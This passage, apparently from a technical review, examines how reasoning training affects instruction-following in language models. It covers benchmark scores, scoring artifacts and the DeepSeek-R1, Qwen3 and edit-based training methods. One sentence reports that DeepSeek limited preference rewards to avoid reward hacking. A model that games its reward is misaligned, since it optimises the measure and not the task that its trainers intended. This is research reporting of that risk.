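The classifier raised the average score by almost five points over reasoning first, but only back to about the level of answering directly. Self-reflection was more useful for capable models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1 and DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3, both above their direct-answer scores, but required a second pass. On ComplexBench, which has more complicated instructions, self-reflection lowered most scores.

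Built-in reasoning generally lowers adherence less than these prompts do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2 with its thinking mode on and 90.6 with it off. In Senthil Kumar's tests, no Qwen3 model lost more than 3.5 points from thinking.

Thinking can even help when an instruction conflicts with a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against the conventions they learn in training. Qwen3 models consistently did better on this benchmark with thinking on, as did ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6. The study suggests that thinking gives the model a chance to reconsider habits from SFT.

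### Cut-off answers and traces scored as answers

Some of the apparent loss of adherence could come from how the studies scored the models. A reasoning model can reach its token limit before it gives an answer. Fu and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens and don't explain how they scored cut-off ones. If a model complies in half of its finished responses and every cut-off response counts as a failure, an increase in cut-off responses from 5% to 25% lowers the score from 47.5% to 37.5%, even though the model follows instructions just as well when it finishes.

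Hard problems are the most likely to exceed the limit, so cut-off answers could explain some of the link between long traces and poor adherence. They are less likely to explain the forced-thinking result, which came from easy GSM8K problems.

A verifier may also check the thinking trace as part of the answer. English traces nearly always contain commas and capital letters, so an answer that avoids both would still fail. Scoring software can remove the trace only if it can tell where the answer starts. This may be why the tag reward helped Qwen2.5-7B, which complied on 61 problems with the reward and 44 after GRPO alone. Fu and colleagues also found that models without tags generally followed instructions worse than others of similar size.

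Li and colleagues say they score the answer, but one of their examples contradicts this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an Italian haiku without commas, and they counted it as breaking the no-comma rule because the reasoning contained commas. The same output passed the Italian-only rule even though the reasoning was in English, so it isn't clear which text the verifier checked.

Their scores for some models also look too low. The table compares them with the instruction-level loose scores in *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025).

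| Model | Li and colleagues, direct answer | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16.8 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 81.3 |

The gaps of about 40 points for the two distilled models are far too large to be sampling noise. But either cutting off answers or scoring the reasoning traces could cause them, so Li and colleagues' results for these models are weak evidence about adherence.

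Senthil Kumar's comparison avoids the second problem because he removed the trace and gave only the final answer to IFEval's official checker. The small falls he found are therefore a better guide to how thinking affects the answer. Ai2 also removed traces when it evaluated Olmo 3 Think, so scored traces can't explain that model's fall after DPO.

Fu and colleagues don't say whether they removed the reasoning traces from the three reasoning models' outputs before scoring them on IFEval. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B could hardly have scored 78.7% if its traces had been scored too, so its 12-point loss is probably mostly real. The 23-point losses of the other two models are less certain.

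### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

Two large training programmes suggest that adherence depends on what follows the reasoning stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that the company DeepSeek trained from the same pre-trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through GRPO alone, with no SFT. It was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it sometimes mixed languages and its output was hard to read.

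DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, a larger round of SFT, and a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. DeepSeek reports that IFEval scores were higher after the first SFT stage than in R1-Zero, and that the final stage mainly improved instruction following and user preference. However, the stages aren't one continuous run, because the larger round of SFT started again from the pre-trained model, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

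R1-Zero had weak instruction adherence after reasoning training alone. The pre-trained model had never learned to follow instructions reliably, so this doesn't show that reasoning training lowered adherence.

The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training also used preference data, though not through DPO. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared for helpfulness, and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use risked reward hacking. Training that restores adherence can therefore include preference pairs.

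Alibaba's Qwen3 followed a similar sequence. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists its stages as SFT on long traces, reinforcement learning for reasoning, "thinking mode fusion" and general reinforcement learning. Thinking mode fusion is SFT on answers with and without traces, which lets users switch thinking off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that only the two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through this stage. Smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the flagships.

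According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the last training stage improved instruction following in both modes, but scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench fell in thinking mode over the last two stages. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the loss for the sake of versatility. Training for adherence can therefore weaken reasoning somewhat, the reverse can also happen, and neither effect requires DPO.

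### Restoring adherence while keeping the maths

Ren and colleagues tried to improve adherence in existing reasoning models without this trade-off. They applied GRPO to a mixture of constrained prompts and ordinary maths and science questions, so the reward covered both abilities. They split each five-constraint prompt into a series of prompts with one constraint, then two, and so on, because a model learns little from a prompt it almost always fails.

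Ren and colleagues used code to check constraints such as JSON format. For constraints that code can't check, such as imitating an author's style, they trained a small classifier. For example, if the fourth constraint asked for Shakespeare's style, the model's answer to the prompt with all four constraints became a positive example, and its answer to the prompt with only the first three became a negative one. They describe the method as free of external supervision, although GPT-4o wrote the constraints.

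| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Prompts gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 38.1 | 54.0 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7 | 65.8 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 74.9 | 83.5 | 47 |

These are prompt-level strict scores, and all three gains are well above noise. The 7B model's average on six reasoning and knowledge tests was 52.0 before and after training. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 38.7 to 36.0, a drop of less than one problem out of 30, while its score on FOLIO, a logic test, rose from 69.5 to 71.9.

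The training constraints overlapped with IFEval's, but the 7B model also improved from 55.2 to 60.7 on ComplexBench, whose constraints the team had kept out of training. Part of the IFEval gain may come from the model learning to separate its reasoning from its answer. In one example, the untrained 7B model gave its thoughts about a poem instead of the poem itself, and the trained model wrote the poem.

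### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also set constraints on the thinking trace, such as a word limit or a required language. Following them is a different skill from exact adherence in the answer, and reasoning models are often bad at it. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on ReasonIF, a benchmark of such instructions, and found that only 13% of its traces complied.

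Their method corrects the model's own traces. An editor, either a program or GPT-5, finds the first breach and replaces as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor corrects the next breach in the same way. Training then increases the probability of the corrected tokens, while a penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to the original on the rest of the trace. In the offline version, the corrections come from the starting model's traces. In the online version, the team collects new corrections during training.

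| Training | ReasonIF | New kinds of reasoning instruction | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the corrected traces | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits, offline | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits, online | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The team tested the models on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level maths problems, without reasoning instructions. The online version lowered the score by only two points, which is within noise, while imitating GPT-5 lowered it by 18. Imitating another model's complete traces seems to damage reasoning more than learning to obey the instructions does. GRPO never taught the model to write its reasoning in JSON, probably because the starting model never did so and every attempt got the same reward.

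Yakovleva and colleagues then tested whether control over the trace improves the answer. Using the online method, they taught the model to draft an answer while thinking, check it against the constraints and revise it if needed. They trained on three of IFEval's constraint types, with one constraint per prompt. On single-constraint prompts, the average pass rate for the trained types rose from 85% to 96% when the team asked for the procedure. For other types, it went from 93% to 91%, which is within noise.

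Checking a draft in the thinking trace helps only if the model detects that the draft breaks an instruction. The model flagged and revised only 18% of 631 non-compliant drafts, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so the procedure repaired about one non-compliant draft in nine.

The study also proposes a DPO version of the method but leaves testing it to future work. The editor's correction would be the chosen text, and the model's original tokens would be the rejected text. These pairs would resemble Phi-4's single-token pairs, except that the label would depend on whether the text follows an instruction instead of whether it leads to the right answer.
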